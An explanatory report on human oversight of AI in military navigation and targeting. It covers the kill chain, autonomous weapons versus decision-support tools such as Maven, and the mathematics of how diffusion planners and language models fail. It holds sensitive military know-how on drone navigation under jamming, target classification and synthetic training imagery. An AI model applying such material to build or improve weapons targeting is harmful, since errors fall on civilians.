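# Human oversight of AI in military navigation and targeting

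## What does AI do in military navigation and targeting, and where do people come in?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer vehicles, to find and rank possible targets and, in some weapons, to select and attack targets. Human oversight means that people control this use by setting limits before a machine starts work, approving or rejecting what it proposes, watching it, stopping it, and examining the results afterwards. How much of this they can do depends a good deal on the software, because the term "AI" covers several different techniques.

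An image classifier sorts pictures, or parts of pictures, into categories such as "tank" and "truck". A search algorithm finds the shortest route across a map by following rules a programmer wrote. A generative model produces new samples, such as text, images or routes, that resemble its training data. Generative models include language models, which power chatbots, and diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture or a route remains. The military examples in Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) span these types of AI: computer vision to identify targets, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to plan routes, and language models to summarise intelligence and suggest courses of action.

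Generative models are a recent addition to military navigation and targeting. The autonomy in weapons already in service often relies on older AI methods or computer vision, as Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both formerly at the Pentagon, explain in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*.

### Three decisions

Horowitz and Kahn also distinguish three decisions that people often confuse in public debate: leaders decide to start an operation, commanders and their staffs choose targets within it, and an operator uses a particular weapon against one of those targets. In the American-led air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, AI reportedly played a large part in choosing targets. According to Human Rights Watch, US forces relied on Palantir's command platform, the Maven Smart System, and Anthropic's language model,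 Claude, to identify priority targets and help select munitions. The decision to launch the campaign and the guidance inside each missile or bomb were separate matters.

A commander can rely heavily on software to choose a target and then hit it with an ordinary bomb, or choose a target by eye and fire a missile that steers itself. Rules for autonomous weapons do not cover the targeting software used in the first case, even though it may be the source of a mistake.

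### One mission, from route to strike

In a hypothetical mission, a drone flies out to look for enemy artillery. Its video goes to a targeting staff, and a strike may follow. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* divides it into six stages: find, fix (establish exact coordinates), track, target (choose the means of attack), engage and assess. Real systems and experiments, some of them civilian, exist for each part of the mission.

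The drone first needs a route. A person normally chooses the destination and can also limit where and when the drone may fly. Software can then handle the rest of the navigation. In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Scharre calls it meaningless to describe a machine as autonomous without naming the task, because the same machine may navigate entirely by itself while a human keeps full control of its destination.

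Older planning programs treat the route as a search problem. *Optimal Path Planning with Localization constraints* (Mundane, Mishra and Sujit, 2026) describes a program for a drone that has no satellite navigation and gradually loses track of its position unless it passes near a mobile-phone mast. The program searches for the shortest path and uses a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating position and its uncertainty, to rule out any path where the uncertainty would exceed a set limit, which a supervisor can read and tighten.

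A diffusion planner learns from examples what a good path looks like. The planner in *DroneDiffusion* (Valuev, Zhura and colleagues, 2026) takes in a camera image, a goal, the drone's starting speed and a map of places where glare or glass makes the camera unreliable, then generates 24 waypoints covering a little over two seconds of flight. The team trained it entirely in simulated warehouses and tested it in a controlled indoor space. When they checked its paths against a precise scan of that space, 14.7% ran into something. A hand-written correction that pushes each path away from obstacles cut the figure to 7.8%. An older planner with no learned component did slightly better, at 6.7%, but it sent 20.5% of its waypoints through areas where the camera was unreliable, compared with 12.9% for the diffusion planner.

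If an enemy jams satellite navigation (GNSS), such as GPS, during a flight, a drone has to find its position another way, for example by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Gao, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation*, tested a system that does this without a generative model. An image-recognition model turns each camera view into a numerical description, and a particle filter (software that tracks many possible positions at once) gives more weight to the positions that match the map. In simulations on benchmarks made from overhead imagery, the drone reached its goal in 91% of trials when the map was mildly out of date and in 60% when a disaster had changed the ground. A more conventional system, which keeps only one position estimate, succeeded in 51% and 8% of trials, respectively. If that estimate is wrong, the drone follows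 a route that would be correct from the estimated position, and nothing on board detects the error.

Jamming can also cut the radio link, leaving the operator unable to correct the drone. People's part in this stage mostly comes before take-off, when they choose the map, check how old it is and decide what the drone should do if it gets lost.

An image classifier scans video of the search area. Ukraine's version, Avengers, runs inside DELTA, the country's combat information system. Avengers was trained on five million labelled frames from military missions, a dataset that the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine also opens to developers. The ministry says Avengers identifies 70% of enemy equipment in real time, across more than 100,000 video streams a month. That figure doesn't measure how often the software mistakes a farm vehicle for a gun carriage. An analyst can check the image and object,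 but the ministry also says AI can save analysts up to 90% of the time they spend on imagery, and some of that time is saved because nobody looks at the raw video.

The detections then pass to software that combines them with other intelligence and ranks possible targets. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes AI tools on Maven for fusing data, tracking people and objects, comparing courses of action, matching weapons to targets and estimating collateral damage. These are separate tools and can use different models. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional attack and gives the type of model used at each step. Image networks flag unusual activity at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area, and a language model translates a text intercepted from it as containing the words "launching soon". The analyst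 cannot read the dialect and the duty translator is away. A scoring program uses calls, social media and camera sightings to give the phone's owner seven out of ten, the score at which it classes a person as a member of the enemy force. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating, skips some of the evidence, and confirms it.

Airwars is a critic of these systems and wrote the story to make a point, but the way the story divides work between people and models is still instructive. People give approval throughout, as when the analyst confirms the rating and a commander signs off on the next step, but each of them is looking at something a model has already translated, scored or summarised.

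If the staff approves the artillery as a target, someone has to strike it, which in Ukraine in 2024 usually meant a pilot steering a small drone by hand until impact. Of the nearly two million drones Ukraine contracted for that year, only 10,000, or about 0.5 percent, definitely used AI guidance, according to research by the analyst Kateryna Bondar reported in Breaking Defense (2025). The guidance took over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres so that the drone could still reach its target if jamming cut the pilot off. Drones of this kind still generally needed an operator to identify the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025).

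Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted Russian V2U drones found no components that would let an operator control them, but enough onboard computing to run perception and decision software. In an April 2026 report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the Washington think tank CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat.

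After a strike, software can compare images to estimate the damage, and people decide whether to attack again. They can also review the models' outputs and what the operators saw, if these were recorded.

### Advice to a person, or an attack by a machine

Maven is a decision-support system, which means it is software that analyses data and recommends targets or plans to people. It is not itself a weapon. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, though states still disagree over the legal definition. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy. Its operator launches it towards an area where enemy radars may be. The Harpy circles there until it detects a radar that meets its criteria, then dives into the radar. Scharre points out that the operator does not know which radar it will hit.

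The practical difference between autonomous weapons and decision support is how a mistake leads to harm. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the path as direct for autonomous weapons and indirect for decision support. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, it attacks unless something prevents it. If Maven makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore concentrate on limits set beforehand (on target types, duration and area) and on ways to intervene, such as a switch that shuts the weapon down. With decision support, preventing harm depends almost entirely on whether the user can challenge, correct or ignore a wrong output.

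The boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest. The American Patriot air-defence system, which the Pentagon fielded in the 1980s, can work in two modes. In manual mode, it detects and selects an incoming threat, and the operator decides whether to fire. In auto-fire mode, it fires by itself. Changing the setting can move the same launcher from one category towards the other, which is why Blanchard and Bruun want policymakers to consider how a force configures a system as well as what the system is.

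Most of this predates generative AI, as Patriot also shows. Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, told the interviewer Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that around 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. Many run on fixed rules. One example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships. When more missiles approach than the crew can handle, the operator switches on an algorithm that targets and shoots at them. Horowitz also describes a newer design that adds an image classifier, which developers train to recognize, for example, Russian tanks. The weapon flies to an area, switches on its sensor, checks images until it finds a match, and then attacks.

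Language models are poorly suited to autonomous weapons. Horowitz argues that these weapons generally operate without a data link, so they cannot use a model that runs in a distant data centre, and nobody has yet settled how to test a language model for such a dangerous job. In October 2026, Horowitz and Kahn still thought it was unclear what a language model would add. For now, language models mostly help targeting staff read and summarise material.

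### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of oversight often use three phrases. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve the action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. Patriot has an operator in the loop in manual mode and on the loop in auto-fire mode, while a Harpy has a human out of the loop after launch.

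Phrases such as "in the loop" describe who can do what, but not how much the person knows. Scharre gives the case of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot has no picture of the target and relies on a computer's account of radar returns, altitude, speed and identification signals. The pilot is in the loop by any definition, but may have little means of finding out if the computer has the wrong aircraft. For this reason, *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy, rejects the idea that an operator under extreme time pressure, with no more information than the system has, can reliably overrule its individual decisions.

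They also don't show how much time the person has. American forces test Maven in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon, where, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, 20 soldiers handled a targeting workload that had occupied 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The next goal was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 soldiers shared those decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision, with no breaks. A supervisor on the loop can be even worse off, because the operator of an air-defence system may not learn that it is malfunctioning until it has fired at the wrong target.

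An approval can also become outdated before the attack happens. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of a brigade sending a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. Somebody approved an attack on the formation, but it is unclear whether that person also approved a hunt for single tanks across the surrounding area, or who is responsible if the swarm hits the wrong target.

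More hands-on control is not always safer. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) cites the catapult launch of an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck, and a pilot who corrects it by hand makes a crash more likely. So the Navy's flight manual tells pilots to try to "remain out of the loop" during the launch while they monitor it closely.

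## How do diffusion models go wrong?

The drone planner that Valuev and colleagues built put about one path in seven through an obstacle before its hand-written correction was applied. A planner can fail like this because its camera gives it misleading images or because the scene is new to it. Diffusion models can also fail because of how they produce samples, even if every training example was good.

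### From noise to a route

Training starts from a good example, x₀. For a picture, x₀ is a list of pixel values. For a route, it is a list of waypoints. The forward process then adds a little random noise at each of many steps, 1,000 in the drone planner's case:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

Here ε is fresh noise drawn from a bell curve, and βₜ is a small number that sets how much of it step t adds. The steps combine into a single formula, so a program can jump straight to any noise level:

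xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

ᾱₜ is the product of (1 − β) over the first t steps. It falls from near 1 to nearly 0, by which point almost nothing of the route is left.

A neural network receives xₜ and t and estimates the noise. Call its estimate ε̂. Training adjusts the network to make the average squared difference between ε and ε̂ as small as possible. To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise and runs the reverse process, which at each step removes part of the estimated noise and adds a small random amount, σₜ · z:

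xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · z

Dividing the estimated noise by −√(1 − ᾱₜ) gives an estimate of the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density. The score is like an arrow at every location, directed toward more probable samples, with a length that shows how steeply the log density rises. The model generates a sample by following these arrows while the noise decreases.

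The model described so far would produce any plausible route to anywhere. To turn it into a planner, engineers give the network extra inputs, c, so that it estimates ε̂(xₜ, t, c). For the drone, c is the starting speed, goal, camera image and map of unreliable areas. The network learned from about 20,000 simulated routes which paths go with which inputs. Nothing in the equations checks for collisions, so the planner avoids a pillar only to the extent that similar images in training were paired with paths that avoided similar pillars.

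### Between two good routes

Suppose that safe routes pass an obstacle either 2 m to the left or 2 m to the right, equally often, and that the routes on each side have a spread (standard deviation) of 0.2 m. Let x be the sideways position of a route as it passes. The density has two peaks, or modes, at −2 and 2, and its score works out as

s(x) = (−x + 2·tanh(50x)) / 0.04

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that climbs from −1 to 1, the 0.04 is 0.2 squared, and the 50 is 2 divided by 0.04. The −x term pulls routes towards the middle, and the tanh term pushes them towards the nearer side. The tanh term is stronger almost everywhere in the gap between the modes. The score is −48 five centimetres left of centre and +48 five centimetres right of it. The slope at the centre is (100 − 1)/0.04 = 2,475, and most of the change between those two scores happens within about 2 cm of the centre.

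Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, and training barely penalises a network for smoothing this one, because almost no training examples fall at the centre when the noise is low. The density there is about 4 × 10⁻²² of the density at a peak.

Suppose the network learns the same curve with the switch spread over half a metre, 2·tanh(2x) instead of 2·tanh(50x). Late in the process, a route that is 5 cm right of centre moves by 0.04 times the score. The true score sends it to 2·tanh(2.5) = 1.97 m, which is safe, but the smoothed score sends it to 2·tanh(0.1) = 0.20 m. If the obstacle extends 1 m either side of its centre, the smoothed score's route goes through it.

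More steps would move the route out of the gap, with the next two taking it to 0.76 m and then 1.82 m. But sampling ends at a fixed step, and any route still in the gap then stays there. With one step left, only routes within 1.1 cm of the centre remain in the gap under the true score, compared with those within 27 cm under the smoothed score.

This simplified arithmetic leaves out the random noise and the earlier steps, in which the true score is smoother and pushes most routes to one side or the other. Few routes should therefore still be near the centre at the end, so the failure should be rare in a case this simple.

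### The experiments behind the account

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) explains this failure and named it mode interpolation. The paper counts a sample as a hallucination if the real data have zero or negligible density at that point, and as mode interpolation if it also lies on a line between two legitimate samples.

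The simplest test used numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The researchers trained a model on 50,000 of these and drew 100 million samples. Some fell between the clusters, where there was no training data. More training data and more sampling steps each made such samples rarer. When the researchers moved the cluster at 3 to 4, far fewer samples landed in the widened gap. They then replaced the network's score with the true one, which is easy to calculate for three bell curves, and the in-between samples disappeared. This is the best evidence for the account, because the swap changed the score but not the sampling procedure.

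In a second test, the team arranged 25 clusters in a square grid, and samples appeared between nearest neighbours. When the team rotated the grid into a diamond, no samples appeared between clusters that shared a horizontal line but were not nearest neighbours.

The third test used small black-and-white images with separate columns for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, each of which appeared half the time. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated images did. Averaging two training images pixel by pixel would produce a grey smear rather than a second sharp square. The team found the blending in the network's internal representation, where images with two squares lay between groups of valid images.

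Finally, they trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and it produced hands with missing or extra fingers. They labelled roughly 130 of the generated hands themselves, and 40 were wrong. The case for mode interpolation is weaker here. Nobody can calculate the true score for photographs of hands, so they argued by analogy with the shapes.

### How well it has held up

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested the cause directly by making the score smoother on purpose. They penalised large weights in the network, or gave it less data, and more samples fell into the gaps. They also proved a lower bound on the density a model gives to a point at distance δ from the real data:

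p(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

C is the lowest density at the edge of the real data, S is the largest size of the score, and L is the fastest rate at which the score changes. A smooth score has a small L, which raises the lower bound on the density in the gap, so the gap can't be empty. A steep score lowers the bound, but the actual density doesn't necessarily fall with it.

The practical results are more persuasive. When the team trained models to have steeper scores, invalid playing cards fell from 22.4% to 2.3% of one model's output, and invalid arrangements of shapes from 29.5% to 3.0%. Illegal chess positions fell only from 71% to 56%. For hands, error in the score accounted for under half of the variation in hallucinations (R² = 0.44), so much of it may have other causes.

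One possible cause of mistakes in generated images is locality, meaning that the model draws each part of an image without taking account of distant parts. According to *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), the last steps of denoising determine each part from a patch only a few pixels wide, which can leave an image with the wrong number of fingers or sleeves. On small pictures of clothing, the theory reproduced the mistakes of trained networks image by image. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025) describes the same problem in images of four related digits, where the model draws each digit correctly but ignores the relation between them.

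Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, call mode interpolation a partial explanation of hallucinations. They estimated how many independent directions each generated image could vary in, and found that bad hands had spurious extra directions, as if the number of fingers could change. In 128 labelled images, this measure separated good hands from bad ones better than Aithal and colleagues' measure, which used variance during sampling. The two accounts overlap, because Sobieski and colleagues' correction also pushes samples out of the gaps between modes and towards the modes.

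If samples simply run out of time to leave the gap, more sampling steps should help. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that raising the number of steps from 25 to 100 did help on simple synthetic images, but often failed to correct the number of fingers. Mode interpolation is therefore a well-established cause of errors in simple data with separate clusters, but is probably one of several causes in images as complicated as photographs.

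A drone's route lies somewhere between these cases. It takes far fewer numbers to describe than a photograph, and passing left and passing right of a pillar are separate modes. The experiments that isolated the cause used points and pictures, so applying their results to routes is an inference. The closest observation from navigation is in *NaviDiffusor* (2025), which describes a planner for robots that steer by camera. Near an obstacle, the planner's successive plans switched rapidly between left and right. Each plan may be fine by itself, but a vehicle that follows only the start of each one can keep heading towards the obstacle.

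Diffusion models need some smoothing, because a model with the exact score of its training set would only reproduce the training examples. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) shows how smoothing makes samples fill in the space between training points, and proposes that this is how the models produce anything new. Some interpolation is harmless or even wanted, as *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out. In the obstacle example, blending a route at 1.9 m with one at 2.1 m gives another safe route.

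A steeper denoising rule also needs more training data. *Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* (Vu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose a single action, with a cap K on how steeply their denoising rule can change. The mean squared distance from the best action shrinks in proportion to 1/K, and in general no model of this kind can do better. But the paper's bound on the error from learning with limited data grows with √(K/n), where n is the number of training samples. An army with few recordings of flights in a particular kind of terrain therefore can't fix the problem just by demanding a model with a steeper rule.

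### Glare, glass and unfamiliar places

Even a planner with a perfect score would depend on its inputs. Valuev and colleagues designed their planner around a drone camera that measures colour and depth. Lens flare saturates the image and leaves holes in the depth measurements. Glass doesn't show up in the depth measurements, and mirrors and polished floors create phantom objects by reflecting the scene. A planner that treats these readings as accurate can send the drone through a window.

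One remedy is a second model that matches the camera image against phrases such as "a glass surface" and "strong light glare" and maps the matching areas as unreliable. The planner learned to prefer paths outside these areas, which reduced the share of waypoints in them from 16.6% to 14.6% in the version without obstacle correction. Collisions did not decrease. The rate was 13.3% without the map and 14.7% with it, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

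Unfamiliar scenes cause larger failures. *GeoSDF-Diff* (2026) tested planners in cluttered scenes that were not in their training data, and two earlier diffusion planners succeeded only 39.8% and 36.7% of the time. A new version that receives information about the distance to obstacles during denoising succeeded 65.2% of the time, but still failed in about a third of cases. *BayesFP* (2026) tested a robot-arm policy that could already pick up a can by placing a cylinder in the arm's way. Without correction, the arm hit the cylinder in every trial.

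The underlying problem is that a learned planner reproduces the conditions of its training routes. *Training-Free Diffusion Planning with Analytical Local Scores* (2026) describes such planners as map-specific and avoids training by calculating the score from formulas for obstacles, smoothness, speed and the distance between vehicles. Its method plans paths for 300 vehicles among 100 obstacles in under six seconds, which is useful if the obstacles' locations are known. *Rapid and Safe Trajectory Planning over Diverse Scenes through Diffusion Composition* (2025) keeps the learned models but combines several of them, arguing that one alone cannot ensure safety in scenes unlike the training data. It tests this approach on a small racing car.

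Diffusion models can lose rare cases even when the training data include them. Aithal and colleagues cite earlier work in which image models failed to learn concepts with fewer than 10,000 examples. Suppressing hallucinations can make this problem worse. Bhosale and colleagues compared their method with the dynamic guidance mentioned above on a large collection of everyday photographs. Dynamic guidance kept 75% of its images within the range of real photographs but covered only 23% of the variety in the real set. Their own method kept 68% within that range and covered 51% of the variety. A planner tuned in the same way as dynamic guidance might produce plausible routes but miss the unusual one needed when a street is blocked.

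### Steering the planner away from obstacles

The usual answer to collisions is guidance, which means adjusting the sample while the model is still denoising it. The drone planner's guidance works as follows. At each step, the program calculates what the finished path would look like if the current noise estimate were right:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

The program then looks up the distance from each waypoint to the nearest surface in a 3D grid built from the depth camera, and subtracts the drone's radius and a safety margin to get the clearance. Waypoints with more than 0.7 m of clearance receive no penalty. Below that, the penalty rises with the square of the shortfall until the clearance reaches zero, and linearly inside the obstacle. Other terms penalise jerky motion, wrong speed and distance from the goal. The program moves the waypoints to lower the total penalty, spreading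 each correction over neighbouring waypoints to avoid kinks in the path and limiting any one correction to 8 cm. It then mixes the noise back in at the next, lower level and continues.

This correction nearly halved collisions, but the average distance between the end of the path and the goal rose from 0.61 m to 0.72 m, and jerk, a measure of abrupt motion, rose more than fourfold. The older planner with no learned component made shorter and smoother paths.

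These numbers are limited evidence about real flights because they count planned paths that touch something, not crashes. The team flew the drone once through its indoor test space, then replayed the recorded observations offline with different random seeds. The team checked the paths against a 3D scan, but the guidance had only the depth camera's partial view. It could not steer around surfaces the camera had missed, including the glass that the reliability map is meant to flag. The full system produced about 5.5 plans a second on a desktop graphics card and spent two-thirds of the time on the reliability map. That map is fixed for each image and does not account for moving obstacles or rapidly changing light.

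Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Trajectory Planning with CBF-guided Diffusion Model for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, use a stricter idea from control engineering, the control barrier function. For a spherical obstacle with centre c and radius r, the function is

h = ‖p − c‖² − r²

where p is the drone's position. It is positive outside the sphere and negative inside. A safe path must satisfy h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now), with γ between 0 and 1, so the drone may approach the surface only gradually and never cross it. The team converts this condition into a probability of being safe and adds the gradient of its logarithm to the model's score at each denoising step.

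The model was trained on 2,000 demonstrations of 14 aerobatic manoeuvres and tested in simulation on 200 paths among three to five spheres. A path succeeded if it avoided every sphere, stayed within 2 m of a reference path and finished within 1 m of the target.

| Version | Paths that collide | Paths that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle input, no guidance | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| No obstacle input, moderate guidance | 46.5% | 47.5% |
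| No obstacle input, strong guidance | 8.5% | 67.0% |
| No obstacle input, strong guidance with a smoother safety formula | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| Obstacle input, no guidance | 12.0% | 29.5% |
| Obstacle input, moderate guidance | 2.0% | 31.5% |

The version with no collisions failed more often overall than the one that collided in 8.5% of tests, because it strayed too far from the manoeuvre or the target. Zero collisions in 200 tests is still statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1.5%. A control barrier function can give a mathematical guarantee when a controller enforces the condition at every moment, but here the condition only influences the sampling. The program also knows the exact position and size of every sphere, and none of the spheres moves.

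These are university projects from the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology in Moscow and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. None of the planner studies documents fielded military use of a diffusion planner, though this doesn't rule out that an armed force has one. The failure rates come from simulations and laboratory tests, so they aren't the failure rates of a weapon.

*CAPE* (2025) explains that guidance can only steer a diffusion model towards routes the model is able to produce. One earlier project collected 500,000 collision-free paths to give its model a wide enough range of routes. Very strong guidance narrows the range further. *Topological Motion Planning Diffusion* (2026), on robots that trail a cable, finds that heavy collision penalties suppress the randomness that would otherwise let a planner discover a way round the other side of an obstacle.

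### Paths that no vehicle could follow

A diffusion model can plan a path that avoids every obstacle but that the vehicle can't follow. Many diffusion planners generate a sequence of positions and speeds, and *DDAT* (2025) notes that nothing guarantees the vehicle's motors and mass allow it to get from one to the next. Generating control commands instead solves this in principle, because any sequence of commands leads to some real motion. Planners that generate both commands and motion learn from examples how the two fit together, but don't ensure that they match in each new plan.

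*Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) describes a planner that joins short paths into a long one through a maze for a simulated four-legged robot. The start and goal were always right, but in one plan made of nine pieces, the second piece went straight through the walls. A reviewer who checks only a route's start and goal would approve that plan.

Diffusion planners commonly generate a batch of plans, score each for its long-term result, and carry out the first action of the highest-scoring plan. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) points out that the scoring does not check whether the vehicle can carry out that first action, so even the highest-scoring plan can begin with an impossible one.

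Guidance can even cause the problem. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) studies planners that learn a guide towards high-reward plans. At each noise level, the correct guide depends on the logarithm of the average of e^J, where J is the reward of the finished plan. The usual training method learns the average of J, which is lower. Lee and Choi prove that for some samples the resulting error in direction grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the number of values in the plan, so long and detailed plans are the most affected. Their fix finds the stored routes closest to the current sample and pulls the sample back towards the patterns those routes share. This keeps plans realistic, but it again limits the planner to plans similar to those in its data.

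### Invented training pictures

Diffusion models can also affect targeting by generating images used to train target classifiers. Armed forces have few usable photographs of many vehicles, because the images are restricted, expensive to collect and soon out of date. *Generative AI methods for synthesis of image data to train AI*, by Fokkinga, Eker and colleagues, reviews ways to fill this gap. The work comes from the Dutch research organisation TNO and the company John Cockerill Defense, so the military interest is explicit. A developer can generate whole images, insert a vehicle into a real photograph, or convert an existing image, for example from daylight to infrared.

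In one study cited by Fokkinga and colleagues, using diffusion models to generate surroundings for panoramic images made a military object detector 2.5 times as accurate as it was with simpler ways of cropping and joining pictures. But general-purpose models were trained on few images of military vehicles. When Fokkinga and colleagues used one to insert a particular vehicle into a scene, it did not preserve all of the vehicle's features. Another model tends to produce an object of the right class and colour but with the wrong details. A classifier needs those details to tell one armoured vehicle from another, and Fokkinga and colleagues warn that invented features could seriously impair it. Infrared images are also difficult to generate, because many models treat infrared as a visual style, whereas a real heat image depends on temperature and on how each material emits heat.

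Errors can also build up if developers train new generators on the output of old ones. Aithal and colleagues did this repeatedly with their shapes, and the share of invalid images grew exponentially from the initial 5%. Filtering can reverse the trend. Bhosale and colleagues generated playing cards, discarded the invalid ones, added the rest to the training set and retrained. Over six rounds, the invalid share fell from 8.0% to 1.1%. They could filter the cards this way because a program can check a playing card against fixed rules. There is no comparable rule for checking whether a generated tank has the right number of road wheels for its model and year, so somebody who knows the vehicle has to check it.

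### Invented detail in real pictures

A diffusion model can also sharpen a blurred image or fill in missing parts. Many sharp scenes would produce the same blurred image, and the model generates one that resembles its training data. If a vehicle covers only a few pixels, most of the detail in the sharpened version comes from the model.

Researchers have no settled way to measure the false detail that diffusion models add when sharpening an image. *Hallucination Score* (2025) counts any content that could not plausibly have been in the blurred original. It counts content that differs from the true sharp image only to the extent that a viewer would recognise it as anomalous. That makes sense for holiday photographs, but in targeting the dangerous error is one that looks normal, such as a plausible gun barrel on a lorry that was carrying pipes. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) found that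 existing quality measures fail to capture whether generated details have any basis in the true image. It instead uses a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, to check the content of the sharpened image against the true one. This suits laboratory testing but not a live mission, where there is no true image to compare against.

*HalluGen* (2025) tested a detector that uses only the restored picture and the original measurement, without the true image. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.91 for invented details that contradict the measurement, 0.77 for those consistent with it, and 0.73 on the output of real restoration models. An analyst who compares the sharpened image with the raw one faces the same difficulty, because the raw image can't rule out a detail too fine for it to show.

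Sharpening does not always go wrong. *InfScene-SR* (2026) enlarged remote-sensing scenes and found no invented objects in the error maps it presents, where they would appear as compact bright spots. When a program divided the images into labelled regions, its overlap with the correct regions was 0.755 on the sharpened images, almost as high as the 0.758 on real high-resolution ones, and 0.725 on images enlarged by ordinary methods. But these scores are averaged over whole scenes, so one invented vehicle would hardly change them.

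## How do language models go wrong when they support targeting decisions?

Targeting staff also work with text, such as intercepted messages, informants' reports, old files on buildings and units, and orders from headquarters. A language model can help turn these documents into a list of targets and a plan for striking them. Because the model writes fluently even when it is wrong, its mistakes are harder to spot than obvious visual errors in AI-generated images.

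### Three jobs on a targeting staff

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which analysts ask a system for targets in an area. The system combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and local people's posts about troop movements. It returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for a new plan that uses only aircraft already in the area. The new plan involves a bomb with a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer have to weigh the extra risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

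A language model that supports targeting decisions may summarise intelligence, fuse reports from different sources into one account, and propose courses of action (candidate plans). US programmes already use AI for these tasks. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists Claude, for summarising classified intelligence, and Thunderforge, a system from Scale AI and its partners that drafts operations plans and tests them in automated war games. The language model was a late addition to Maven. The blogger benvanroo notes in *Measuring the Machines that Kill* that the platform already had separate vision models for images and other software for picking names out of text.

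### Fluent text from thin evidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model to predict human-written text and then to give answers that people prefer, but neither the training nor the writing process checks a finished sentence against conditions on the battlefield.

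A language model can fabricate details when it continues a report with a plausible next sentence. If the report mentions that a convoy left a depot at night, the model may add a number of trucks that nobody reported. Models can also mistranslate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, described a case from Gaza in an interview about the kill-chain report that the institute wrote with Airwars. A model mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload", and people ended up on a target list before someone caught the error. Two former military leaders cited by the NZ Herald said an internal Israeli audit found that some Arabic-language AI systems failed to understand key slang.

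Models also fill in missing information. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and then deleted a growing share of the sentences. It scored each decision from 0 to 1 on its choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with the full text, 0.74 with 40% of it deleted and 0.52 with 60% deleted. Models rarely became more cautious or asked for more information. When details of terrain and nearby civilians were deleted but troop numbers remained, they often just compared those numbers.

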